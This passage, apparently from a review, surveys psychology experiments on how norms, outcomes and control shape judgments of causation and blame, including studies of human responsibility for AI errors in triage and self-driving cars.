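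The intentions of someone in the background also affect judgments of blame and causation, even if the person who acts knows nothing about them. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told participants that a government's destruction of food stores had caused a famine and that hungry workers then raided a village and killed people. The workers received less blame when the government had planned the raid than when it had destroyed the food by accident (4.4 against 5.3). Across four such stories, participants also agreed more strongly that the people in the background had caused the others to act, or made them do it, when they had intended the result (5.5 against 3.7). The workers were equally hungry and had the same choices in both versions, and further tests suggested that participants were not imagining a harsher famine when the raid was planned.

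### Ratings of control

At least four studies without AI asked about control itself. One of them, a 1996 experiment by Williams and others, varied whether the person could have changed the outcome. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) describes the experiment, in which a cab driver refuses to pick up a couple who are both paraplegic. The couple later drive onto a bridge, which collapses, and they drown. In one version the cab had already crossed the bridge safely, so the couple would have lived if the driver had taken them. In the other, the cab went off the bridge, so they would have died anyway. When the deaths were avoidable, people said the driver had more control and a larger causal role, and they awarded higher damages.

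These ratings changed with the driver's causal influence, as we would expect if people tracked it. But nothing in Martin and Cushman's description of the story suggests that the driver could have known the bridge would fall. If he couldn't have known, he had no control over the deaths, and participants seem to have rated only whether the outcome depended on him.

Martin and Cushman's own experiments varied whether the person had a choice. A doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem in two ways, one with a 66% chance of full recovery and the other with 33%. If the treatment fails, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper. In one version he chooses the better treatment, and in the other he has to use it because the patient is allergic to the alternative. In both versions the patient does not fully recover. Separate groups rated how much control he had over the outcome, how much he caused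 it and how much punishment he deserved, on scales from 1 to 9.

A further experiment replaced the worse treatment with a placebo, which could never have worked. The doctor either chose the real treatment or found that the placebo was out of stock.

| Average rating, 1 to 9 | Chose, weaker treatment available | Forced | Chose, placebo available | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the outcome | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
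| Caused the outcome | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Deserves punishment | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

People assigned slightly more punishment to the doctor who had a choice, even though he chose the best option available. In another experiment, people rated his moral character higher than that of the doctor who had no choice.

The placebo version is more important for control. The patient would not have been cured whichever option the doctor took, yet having a choice still raised the doctor's control rating by about two points. Participants may have been thinking of the moment of decision, when picking the real treatment raised the chance of recovery from 0 to 66%. That would make their answer sensible, but it is wrong as a judgment of whether he could have prevented the failure that actually happened. The ratings of cause do seem to have depended on whether the alternative could have worked.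 The doctor who chose scored 2.9 when the alternative was useless and 3.6 when it was merely weaker, though these scores come from separate experiments. Observers might similarly credit the reviewer with control over all 20 errors because she could press "approve" or "reject" on each, even though for 18 of them she had no way to know which button was right.

In *The Price of Good Intentions*, Sarin and Cushman report that people attribute more control to a well-meaning person whose act turns out badly than to an ill-meaning person whose act turns out well. They suggest that people think well-meaning agents are more able to do better next time. The paper is a conference abstract and gives no figures. Because the two people differ in both intention and outcome, the comparison cannot show which difference changes the control rating. Williams and others varied the person's influence, and Martin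 and Cushman varied his options, so neither experiment shows whether a broken norm alone would raise ratings of control.

It is also unclear whether judgments of control lead to blame. Mandel (2010), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether causality, controllability and foreseeability predicted how much people blamed those involved in a negligent accident. Only ratings of causal impact predicted blame. The study covered a single case, but its result conflicts with theories in which observers weigh what the person could have prevented. If the result holds more widely, the normality effect could lead people to blame a rule-breaker more because she seems more of a cause, even when they judge her control correctly.

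## Why norms and outcomes sway the judgments

People judge someone's part in an event differently when the outcome gets worse or the person breaks a rule, even if the person's influence stays the same. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed four main explanations. Rule-breaking may change which alternatives people imagine. People may want to blame someone and adjust their view of the facts to fit. They may hear "Who caused this?" as "Who is responsible for this?" Or they may treat a violation as evidence of what the person knew or how careful they were. Each explanation can be tested, and not all of them imply that people are making a mistake.

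### Norms and imagined alternatives

Every event depends on countless conditions, and people mention only a few as causes. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give the example of a student who fails a test. She would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she is more likely to think about how much she drank the night before. They propose that people place events on a scale from normal to abnormal, which combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. People imagine something more normal in place of an abnormal event, and if the outcome would then change, the abnormal event seems like a cause. They rarely imagine replacing a normal event, so they overlook how much the outcome depended on it.

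Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which Mr. Jones dies on his way home when a drugged driver runs a red light and hits him. Some participants read that he had left work early, and others that he had taken an unusual route. When participants completed his family's thought "if only...", they mostly changed whichever detail was unusual.

If this explanation is right, a broken norm should matter even when nobody deserves blame. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this with 3,422 people, 327 of them trained philosophers. In one story, a hospital intern needs two signatures to give a patient a new drug. The pharmacist signs as a matter of routine, but the doctor signs even though the hospital forbids the drug because of its side effects. The patient recovers. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's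 did (2.5). They also used an earlier version of the story about two wires and a battery, in which the misplaced red wire scored 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers' answers showed the same pattern.

### A formula for causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that people imagine an act happening more often if it is more normal. When people imagine that the act did not happen, they keep everything else as it was and ask whether the outcome would have been avoided. This is a test of necessity. When they imagine that it did happen, they let the other circumstances vary and ask whether the outcome would still follow, which is a test of sufficiency. The act's causal strength is the average result of these tests:

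strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Here p is how normal the act is, from 0 to 1. If only statistical norms matter, p can be the act's probability. Icard and colleagues assume that forbidding an act also lowers p, but they leave open by how much.

Suppose an insurer wrongly leaves a claim unpaid only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer, through a lapse, lets it pass. The AI errs on half of such claims, so its error has a normality of 0.5. The insurer would have paid without the lapse, so the lapse has a necessity of 1. A lapse leads to harm only when the AI also errs, so its sufficiency is 0.5. A rare lapse (p = 0.1) then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a common one (p = 0.9) scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Yet the harm depends equally on the lapse in both cases, because the lapse was necessary and raised the chance of harm from 0 to 50%.

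The pattern reverses if either mistake alone is enough to cause the outcome, as in the earlier case where the AI and the reviewer both wrongly refuse the same claim. Necessity is then 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score is p.

| | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score if her mistake is rare (p = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Score if her mistake is common (p = 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
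| How her mistake changes the chance of harm | from 0 to 50% | from 50% to 100% |

Icard and colleagues tested whether the same reversal occurs with rule-breaking. They analysed answers from 426 people about four stories in which Suzy follows the rules and Billy either follows or breaks them, for example by entering a room he was told to stay out of. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people's acts, Billy's rating was 5.6 if he broke a rule and 3.4 if he did not. When either act was enough, it was 3.3 if he broke a rule and 4.2 if he did not. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, with 370 people, that used unlikely events instead of rule-breaking (5.6 against 4.6 when both events were needed, and 3.9 against 4.7 when either was enough).

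The formula also predicts how two violations combine. When the outcome needs both acts, the score equals 1 − p(1 − a), where a is the normality of the other act. Lowering p therefore raises the score more when a is already low. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this model in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. The results from the library-book and similar stories described earlier fit it, since breaking a rule raised a person's rating most when the other person had broken one too.

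The formula fits the exact ratings less well. Across the 100 combinations of probabilities in Morris and colleagues' game with coloured balls, the formula's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.73 when Joe needed both colours and 0.64 when either was enough. But when every ball in the first box was green, the causal rating for drawing green fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend at other probabilities. This may be because there was no other colour to imagine drawing.

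Konuk and colleagues describe a rival model by Quillien and Lucas, in which people judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across the versions of events they imagine. If the imagined versions depend only on how normal the events are, the rare lapse scores 0.69 and the common one 0.30 when both lapses are needed for the outcome, and the scores swap when either is enough. The rival model also gives an act a higher score when the other sufficient cause is rare. Morris and colleagues found this effect in people's ratings, but Icard and colleagues' formula does not produce it. Under both models, an act's score depends on how normal the act is, even when its influence stays the same.

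Imagined alternatives may also explain why people overlook someone who disables a safeguard. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, because the person prevents something that would have prevented an outcome. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives the example of Mike knocking over a bottle that Jack would have caught if Peter had not stopped him. Most people see Mike as more of a cause of the spill than Peter, although the spill depended on both. The insurance manager who sets the ten-second limit is in Peter's position, since the limit stops the reviewer from catching the AI's errors. People may overlook the manager unless the limit itself seems abnormal.

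### The wish to blame

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people who assign blame look for three kinds of control. Behavior control is whether the person acted freely and on purpose. Causal control is how much the act affected the outcome, including whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Outcome control is whether the person wanted and foresaw the outcome, or at least should have foreseen it. The insurance reviewer lacks outcome control over the 18 errors she could not spot, because nobody in her position could have foreseen which approvals would do harm.

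Alicke accepts that people weigh these facts. He cites an experiment by Wells and Gavanski in which an employer orders a dish containing wine for an employee, who has a fatal allergic reaction. People saw the employer's choice as more of a cause when the other dish he considered had no wine than when it did too. But people also react immediately to the person, the act and the harm. If the reaction is negative enough, they exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence or look for evidence that supports blame. Alicke calls this blame validation.

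If he is right, a worse outcome should make a person seem more of a cause, and breaking a rule should never make anyone seem less of one. Alicke, Rose and Bloom tested the effect of outcomes in *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control* by giving 319 students new versions of the hospital drug story. A doctor who broke the policy scored 17.1 out of 21 as a cause when the patient died and 14.2 when the patient lived. For a doctor who refused the drug, the scores were 10.0 and 11.9, which did not differ reliably. Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation depends only on whether the act was abnormal, so it does not predict that the outcome matters. But the students had a good reason to treat the outcomes differently. The hospital had banned the drug because it could be dangerous, so a death after taking it is easy to trace to the drug, while a recovery might have happened without it.

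A second story avoids that problem. Turnbull comes home unexpectedly, meets Edward Poole on the stairs and shoots him. Depending on the version, Poole is a dangerous ex-convict who has broken in or a physician who has come to feed the cat. The 260 participants rated Turnbull as more of a cause of the death when Poole was the physician (8.4 out of 9, against 6.6). But when an autopsy showed that Poole had a fatal aneurysm at almost the moment of the shot, the ratings were 5.1 and 4.8, too close to count as a difference. When he instead had a brain tumor that would have killed him within weeks, the gap remained (8.5 against 7.5). People therefore took influence into account when the shot clearly made no difference, but when it did make a difference, their dislike of the outcome seems to have raised their ratings.

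Alicke and colleagues found that once they controlled for blame, Poole's identity no longer predicted how strongly people rated Turnbull as a cause. This fits the idea that blame comes first, but the same people gave both ratings, so the order in which they formed the two judgments remains uncertain. The physician may also have looked less like a burglar, which would make Turnbull seem more careless.

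Alicke and colleagues also tried to separate an unusual act from a bad one. In their story, a student gets the last A in a class graded on a curve, which keeps another student out of her preferred medical school. Participants saw him as less of a cause of her loss when he was the only one on his dormitory floor who refused to cheat (2.6 out of 9) than when nobody on the floor cheated (4.1). His honesty was more unusual in the first case, so his rating should have been higher there if unusual acts always seemed more causal. But he was also obeying the general rule against cheating, and Alicke and colleagues acknowledge that this rule conflicts with the norm on his floor. The experiment is therefore a weak test of a theory that combines norms about what people usually do with norms about what they should do.

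The reversal in Icard and colleagues' stories is the strongest evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation, because Billy seems less of a cause when he breaks a rule, even though he is behaving worse. The researchers don't rule out a smaller role for blame. When both acts were needed, breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating least in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

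### Hearing "cause" as "responsible"

Perhaps people answer correctly but interpret the question differently than researchers intend. In *Two types of typicality* (2012), Sytsma, Livengood and Rose suggested that ordinary statements about causes are partly statements about responsibility, and Samland and Waldmann (2016) likewise attributed the effect of norms to how people understand the question. *Following the FAD* tests three philosophical theories of causation against ordinary people's answers about variations on a simple story. None of the theories matches the answers on its own, but two can when combined with Sytsma and colleagues' idea.

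*Causation and norms of proper functioning* summarises evidence for the view that "caused" can simply mean "is morally responsible for". Breaking a moral norm affects how people judge human beings but not objects, and the effect depends on what the person knew. Both findings fit this view. But if it were the whole explanation, people should not care which wire was in the wrong place, and they do. Defenders of the view can reply that people tend to treat even objects as if they were agents. The reversal is also a problem for them, since breaking a rule does not make a person less responsible for an outcome.

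### A violation as evidence

People may also infer something relevant about a person from the violation. In the hospital story, the doctor knows about the drug's side effects and the pharmacist only checks the stock, so the doctor's higher rating could reflect his knowledge rather than the broken policy. This would match *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, where participants gave knowledgeable people higher causal ratings. But knowledge raised those ratings by changing which alternatives participants imagined, so this explanation overlaps with Hitchcock and Knobe's.

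If norm violations matter only as evidence of what people knew, their effect should disappear when a story states what everyone knew, but many stories leave this out. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado say that the knowledge of the people involved is often neglected, and they controlled for it when they compared Icard and colleagues' formula with a competing theory. Inference about knowledge also can't explain the ratings of wires, because wires have no knowledge.

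### When nobody could have known

In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) used a story in which no one could have foreseen the effect. Alice and Zoe work in different rooms and both sometimes log in to a central computer. Nobody knows that whenever two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address, deletes emails containing viruses, or deletes emails with important customer information, depending on the version of the story. The researchers also varied who logged in first and whether Zoe broke a rule. They asked 1,283 people who had caused the effect (Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure) and another 739 to rate how much blame or praise each woman deserved.

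When the women logged in together and broke no rule, 81.5% of participants chose "both" for the empty email. When the computer deleted customer emails instead, 48.6% chose "both", and the share choosing "neither" rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. Deleting viruses gave almost the same answers as sending the empty email. So the bad outcome made people less willing to call anyone a cause, the opposite of what blame validation predicts. Blame ratings were close to zero and did not differ reliably between the bad and neutral versions, so a change in blame can't explain the drop. Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation doesn't predict it either, because neither woman did anything abnormal.

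Reuter and colleagues suggest that people connect cause with moral responsibility and refuse to hold someone responsible for a bad effect that she neither intended nor foresaw. This would fit the idea that people hear "cause" as "responsible", but they did not ask about responsibility, so the suggestion is untested. The result also differs from the stories about accidents, in which a worse outcome raised blame mainly by making the person seem more negligent. In the computer story, nobody could have known better, so people had little reason to suspect negligence. If that explains the difference, clearly explaining that the reviewer could not have spotted an error might keep people from naming her as its cause.

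A broken rule changed the answers even more. In some versions, only Alice may log in during the morning, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. When Zoe broke this rule and the computer sent the empty email, 80.4% of participants named her as the only cause, and just 12.0% chose "both". Nobody knew about the fault, so her violation was no evidence that she foresaw the effect. The rule also has nothing to do with emails, so a rule's purpose may matter less than the small effect of John's cocaine suggested. People may instead care whether the forbidden act itself contributed to the outcome, as Zoe's logging in did and hiding cocaine did not. Reuter and colleagues point out that some participants may have reasoned differently. If Zoe had never logged in during the morning and the effect had never happened before, her login would look like the thing that had changed.

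Timing also mattered. When neither woman broke a rule and one logged in half an hour before the other, 43.9% of participants named the later one as the only cause of the empty email and 39.5% named both. But when Zoe broke the rule and logged in first, 62.7% named her alone and only 14.7% named Alice. A human who approves an AI's proposal usually acts last, so people may see her as more of a cause, unless someone broke a rule earlier.

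The table shows which results each explanation can account for by itself.

| Result | Imagined alternatives | Wish to blame | "Cause" heard as "responsible" | Violation as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaker more of a cause when both acts are needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-breaker less of a cause when either act is enough | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misplaced wire more of a cause | Yes | No | Only if people treat wires as agents | No |
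| Shooter more of a cause when the victim is innocent | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Unforeseen bad effect makes people less willing to name a cause | No | No | Possibly | No |

No explanation covers every result, so more than one of them is probably at work.

### Mistakes and answers to other questions

If people adjust the facts to justify blame, as Alicke's model holds, their ratings are mistakes. This model most directly threatens judgments of control, since it implies that people exaggerate all three kinds of control. If people instead hear "cause" as "responsible", they may understand the person's influence perfectly well, and the experimenter is wrong to treat their answers as ratings of influence. Treating a violation as evidence is sensible only if the story leaves open what the person knew.

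Hitchcock and Knobe argue that picking out abnormal events helps people decide what to change. In one of their stories, Lauren is supposed to oil a factory's machines and Jane is not, and a machine breaks down because Lauren forgets. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated Lauren 3.3 as a cause and Jane 0.4, although either could have prevented the breakdown. Making Lauren do her job is a better remedy than sending Jane to do it, which could disrupt Jane's own work. An overseer who fails to make a required check is in Lauren's position.

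The insurance example shows why the same reasoning can make sense for events that are merely rare. If a claim goes unpaid only when the AI errs and the reviewer lapses, correcting a lapse prevents harm half the time, however common lapses are, because the AI errs half the time. Correcting an AI error prevents harm only one time in ten if reviewers rarely lapse, but nine times in ten if they usually do. Someone who wants each correction to do the most good should therefore start with the lapses when lapses are rare and with the AI's errors when lapses are common. Ratings that follow Icard and colleagues' formula show the same pattern, even though the reviewer's influence is the same in both situations. The philosophical commentary *Norms, causes, and alternative possibilities* (2010) also accepts that moral considerations belong in causal judgment, but disputes Knobe's explanation of how they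 affect it.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg show in *Learning from explanations* that listeners can also infer from an explanation how normal the cause was. A manager who hears that a claim went unpaid "because the reviewer missed the error" may therefore conclude that reviewers usually catch such errors, even if this reviewer had ten seconds and no way to detect this one.

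## Experiments that vary how much control the human had over the AI

The stories about pens, signatures and log-ins change a norm but keep each person's influence the same. Other experiments instead vary how much power the human has over an AI, which makes the same mistake and does the same harm in every version of the story.

An experimenter can reduce someone's power over a machine by removing the means of intervening, such as a steering wheel or an approval step, or by making that means less likely to work, for example by giving a driver too little time to react. The insurance reviewer's power to reject a case rarely works. Most of these experiments asked participants about responsibility, blame or liability, and only two of the research teams below also asked about control.

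### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync* describes two online experiments about an AI that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference programme (ESPP 2026) lists Ritsaart Reimann and Markus Kneer as the researchers. In every version, the AI, called Astra, wrongly classes an incoming patient as low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

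In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. They rated her about equally responsible in and on the loop, and much less responsible out of it, a difference of more than 1.39 standard deviations. With that gap, about nine in ten people who read that the nurse was in the loop would rate her more responsible than the average rating for the nurse out of the loop.

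Lawmakers and scholars put a lot of weight on whether a human must approve each decision or may only step in, but Reimann and Kneer stress that ordinary people seem to put almost none on it. Ordinary people have a good case as far as influence is concerned. A nurse who confirms Astra's mistake and a nurse who watches it happen could both have stopped it if they had noticed. Courts sometimes care that the first nurse acted and the second failed to act, but that difference does not change what either could have prevented.

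A second experiment, with 520 people, kept the three positions and also varied how well the system was set up for human control. It used two requirements from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who set out in 2018 what it takes for people to have "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system. Their requirements are known as "track and trace":

- **Track:** the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. An invented triage system that ranked patients by how quickly staff could treat them, and ignored how ill they were, would fail.
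- **Trace:** the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands its abilities, its limits and its likely effects. A hospital would fail if nobody there knew that its system underrated chest pain in young patients.

"Track" here means that a machine responds to human reasons, which is different from a judgment tracking influence. Some participants read about a system that met both requirements, and others read about one that did not. The table shows how much each change mattered for the four parties.

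| Rated party | In compared with on the loop | In or on compared with out of the loop | Track and trace met or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Very similar | Above 1.39 standard deviations | No reliable effect |
| IT staff | Very similar | Above 0.73 standard deviations | 2.1% of the variation |
| Hospital board | Very similar | Above 0.73 standard deviations | 3.4% of the variation |
| Astra | About the same | About the same | No reliable effect |

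Reimann and Kneer call the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but it is small compared with the effect of the loop on the nurse. A gap of 1.39 standard deviations between two equal groups accounts for about a third of the variation in their ratings. Reimann and Kneer conclude that design failures move blame up the chain of decisions without making people care less about who was operating the system.

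It is unclear whether people should have rated the nurse differently, because participants did not rate how much control she had. If nobody in the hospital understood Astra's limits, then presumably the nurse did not either, so she had less chance of spotting the mistake and her rating should have fallen. But if the failure came only from choices by the board and IT staff, and the nurse could still see that the patient was very ill, she had the same control and her rating should not have changed.

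### A car with a manual mode

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, report that observers hold people more responsible when their machine has a manual mode, even if those people lack the time or ability to take control.

In one of the studies that *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, and both drivers are badly hurt. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and half read that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. On seven-point scales, they rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer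 were.

Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but the manual mode reduced the manufacturer's liability. People who owned cars with some self-driving features answered the same way. Studies gave similar results for a robot surgeon that mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that misses a cancer and a stock-picking robot that loses a widow's savings.

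The owner whose car has a manual mode has more influence in one respect, because she could have chosen to drive. How much this counts against her depends on whether we compare the overall chance of a crash or what would have happened on this trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car crashes on one trip in 10,000 when it drives itself and on two in 10,000 when she drives. Schölkopf and Jin's measure scores a choice by how much it raises the chance of harm. Letting the car drive scores zero because it makes a crash less likely. But this crash happened because the car swerved, and she would probably not have swerved, so the crash did depend on her choice by the but-for test.

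In a further study, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injures a child. Some read that the AI was as likely to make a mistake as a human, and others that it was less likely to. Participants blamed the human more when the car had a manual mode, even if the AI was less likely to make a mistake. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that participants believed the human could have done better at that moment in that crash. The manual mode also made participants see the human as more of a cause and think more about how the human might have acted differently, and both were associated with more blame. This fits Hitchcock and Knobe's view that a cause is something people can easily imagine being different, since a manual mode lets them imagine the human acting differently.

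The manual mode is a less clean test of whether people care that the human could not have used it in time. Dinerstein retells the 2035 story without mentioning the owner's reaction time. The car swerves by accident, and some readers may have assumed that an alert owner could have grabbed the wheel. Those readers would have been wrong about the facts of the story, but they would still have been basing responsibility on control.

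Judgments of cause show the same pattern. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants tended to see a human as a substantial cause if they thought the human had even minimal control over the AI's behaviour. In Gazetteer SF's *robotaxis promise safety but legal experts warn of liability risks*, an expert named Widen raises a similar worry about Waymo's driverless taxis, which passengers can stop early by tapping a button in an app. Widen thinks the button gives riders some control and that its presence exposes them to legal risk. However, the button does not let riders steer the car, for example to avoid a pedestrian.

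Arnestad and colleagues asked 97 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars. Most chose the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the car drove better than a person would.

### Drivers who were not paying attention

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked directly how much the human could have done. They gave 250 people with driving licences one of five stories each about a driver called Robyn, and excluded 12 people who failed attention checks. Robyn's car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters an unfamiliar situation and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes.

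In one version, Robyn paid full attention to the road and the car. In the other four, Robyn was distracted, either briefly or for longer. The distraction was either deliberate (looking for a podcast or reading news on the car's screen) or unintended (thinking about dinner or daydreaming about holidays).

Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take over and handle it successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. Beckers and colleagues deliberately left "responsible" undefined, so that participants could take it to mean legal, causal, moral or role responsibility.

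Readers understood that distraction reduces control. They rated the distracted driver about 31 points less aware, and each point of lost awareness went with about half a point less perceived ability to take over. But perceived ability did not predict responsibility. A reader who thought Robyn 50 points less able held Robyn only an estimated 3.5 points less responsible, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With perceived awareness and ability held constant, distraction raised Robyn's responsibility by about 10 points, though this estimate is rough (the 99% interval runs from just above 0 to 21.5).

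Participants held Robyn most responsible in every version. They rated the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower, and they held neither more responsible when Robyn was less able to act.

A natural explanation is that readers held the distraction against Robyn. Robyn's only job was to supervise the car, and a driver who stops supervising is at fault for losing the ability to step in. Lawyers call this principle *actio libera in causa*, an action that is free in its cause. For example, a drunk driver cannot use slow reactions as an excuse, because getting drunk was a choice. Arnestad and colleagues say their own results fit this principle. It would justify Beckers and colleagues' readers in ignoring Robyn's reduced ability to step in, at least when Robyn chose to read the news.

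But readers treated the daydreamer the same way. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction made no reliable difference (about 4 points, with an interval that includes zero), and neither did its length. If readers were punishing a decision to look away, they should have held Robyn more responsible for the podcast than for thinking about dinner. Their written reasons suggest that they were punishing a broader failure. They said that a driver is supposed to supervise and not get distracted, that Robyn had chosen to buy or use such a car, and that the manual explains what the driver must do. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react, and those few gave Robyn less responsibility.

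In the researchers' summary of the stories, both the long and short daydreams leave Robyn inattentive for "a few seconds". This weakens the comparison of long and short distractions, because if participants read those words, they had little reason to tell the two daydreams apart.

Readers also judged the attentive Robyn harshly, holding Robyn far more responsible than the car or its maker, even though Robyn's only failing was not taking over. Some may have reasoned that a driver who was watching and crashed anyway must have been slow or careless. The same inference from a bad outcome made Peter Garmess look negligent.

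Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability, and they plot ratings of the two to show that it usually did. The comparison assumes that 40 points on the ability scale equals 40 points on the responsibility scale, which nobody has shown. It also ignores duty, which participants could have counted as part of responsibility because the question was so broad. The flat relationship between the two ratings is better evidence because it does not depend on matching the scales.

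Even so, the flat relationship does not prove that people ignore ability in general, because in these stories Robyn's ability drops only through Robyn's own lapse. A cleaner test would keep the driver equally attentive in every version and vary only the length of the warning, say one second or ten, so that any loss of ability came from the car.

The car itself may cause much of the loss anyway. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods, and that minds wander most when a task is monotonous. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), also about partly automated driving, adds that a design can weaken control by discouraging drivers from using abilities they still have. Participants in the 2022 study were not told this, and few had much relevant experience. Of the 250, 137 had never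 driven a partly automated car and 64 did so rarely. Beckers and colleagues do not know whether explaining these problems would change people's answers.

### Passengers with no controls

Unlike Robyn, people in a fully driverless car have no steering wheel, so they have no more control over the driving than passengers in an ordinary taxi. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 people to test whether observers treat the two groups alike.

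In the basic story, a driverless car hits a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road. The driving system has malfunctioned, and the person inside was looking at a phone. That person is either the car's owner or a passenger in a driverless taxi. In a third version, the person is a passenger in an ordinary taxi with a human driver. Participants answered questions about cause, blame and legal responsibility, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. In most experiments, participants divided 10 points between the person in the car and one other party, which was the manufacturer, the driverless taxi's maker and operator, or the human taxi driver.

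In a combined analysis of the five experiments that could be pooled, participants assigned the owner of the driverless car 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility than the ordinary taxi passenger, and the driverless taxi passenger 0.67 more. Owning the car therefore explains only part of the gap. The pattern held when participants gave separate ratings instead of dividing points, and when they imagined themselves as the passenger, although people usually judge themselves more leniently. When the person was waiting for the car instead of riding in it, the owner still got more responsibility, but people who had ordered a driverless taxi got about the same amount as those who had ordered an ordinary one.

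Two of the experiments, one in China and one in South Korea, asked about control. Before reading about the crash, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control the person in the car had over the driving. Their ratings for the owner, the driverless taxi passenger and the ordinary taxi passenger did not differ significantly, but they then assigned the three different amounts of responsibility. Participants who thought the passenger had more control did assign more responsibility (the correlation was 0.41 in China and 0.21 in South Korea), but perceived control could not explain why driverless taxi passengers were held more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers.

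Zhai and colleagues therefore tested whether people think passengers in driverless cars should have seen the accident coming. In their last experiment, 369 participants agreed most strongly that the owner of a driverless car should have expected such an accident and its consequences, less strongly that a driverless taxi passenger should have, and least strongly that an ordinary taxi passenger should have. This difference in expected foresight accounted for about 40% of the extra responsibility participants assigned to the owner and 45% of that assigned to the driverless taxi passenger.

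These figures may overstate the role of foresight, because participants rated it after assigning responsibility. Someone who had just given the owner 4 points out of 10 might justify the score by saying that she should have known better, as Alicke's theory of blame validation predicts. Zhai and colleagues also suspect some bias, since driverless passengers may not actually have more foresight.

Participants might be judging the influence a person had by choosing a driverless car over a taxi before the trip began. If driverless cars were more dangerous, that choice would raise the chance of harm, and the person who made it would have more influence than a taxi passenger. Zhai and colleagues think that people do see driverless cars as riskier, so participants' judgments might match the influence they believe the person had.

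The presence of a human taxi driver could be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Participants can hold the driver responsible, and may feel that the driver's failure leaves the passenger with no responsibility. Kominsky and colleagues similarly found that Suzy seemed less of a cause when Billy broke a rule. A driverless car has only a company behind it, so the passenger is the nearest human. Zhai and colleagues accept that naming different parties in each version may have affected the answers, and list closeness to the accident among the explanations they could not rule out.

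### Whether a means exists or would have worked

Across these experiments, people respond most to whether the human had some way to step in. They hold the nurse much less responsible when she has no part in the decision, and the car owner more responsible when the car has a manual mode. Beckers and colleagues describe earlier research on cars that found the same pattern. People shift responsibility from the person inside to the car or its maker when the car has no wheel, pedals or override, but they hold a driver who can override the car about as responsible as someone driving by hand.

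People respond much less to whether stepping in could have worked. The best evidence is that Beckers and colleagues' readers held Robyn no less responsible when Robyn was less able to act, though their view of Robyn's duty may have hidden any effect of ability. The effect of the manual mode also supports this, though readers may have overestimated how much time the owner had.

Passengers in driverless cars had no means of intervening but were still held more responsible than people in taxis, so having a means is not the only thing that counts. But participants who were asked about control mostly judged it correctly. They recognized that a distracted driver is less able to take over, and that a passenger in a driverless car controls the driving no more than a passenger in a taxi. Their judgments stop matching influence when they decide who is responsible. In the insurance example, people might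 therefore accept that the reviewer had no chance of spotting 18 of the errors and still hold her responsible for them, because she had a button to press on every case.

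## Experiments that vary who broke a norm in a human-AI team

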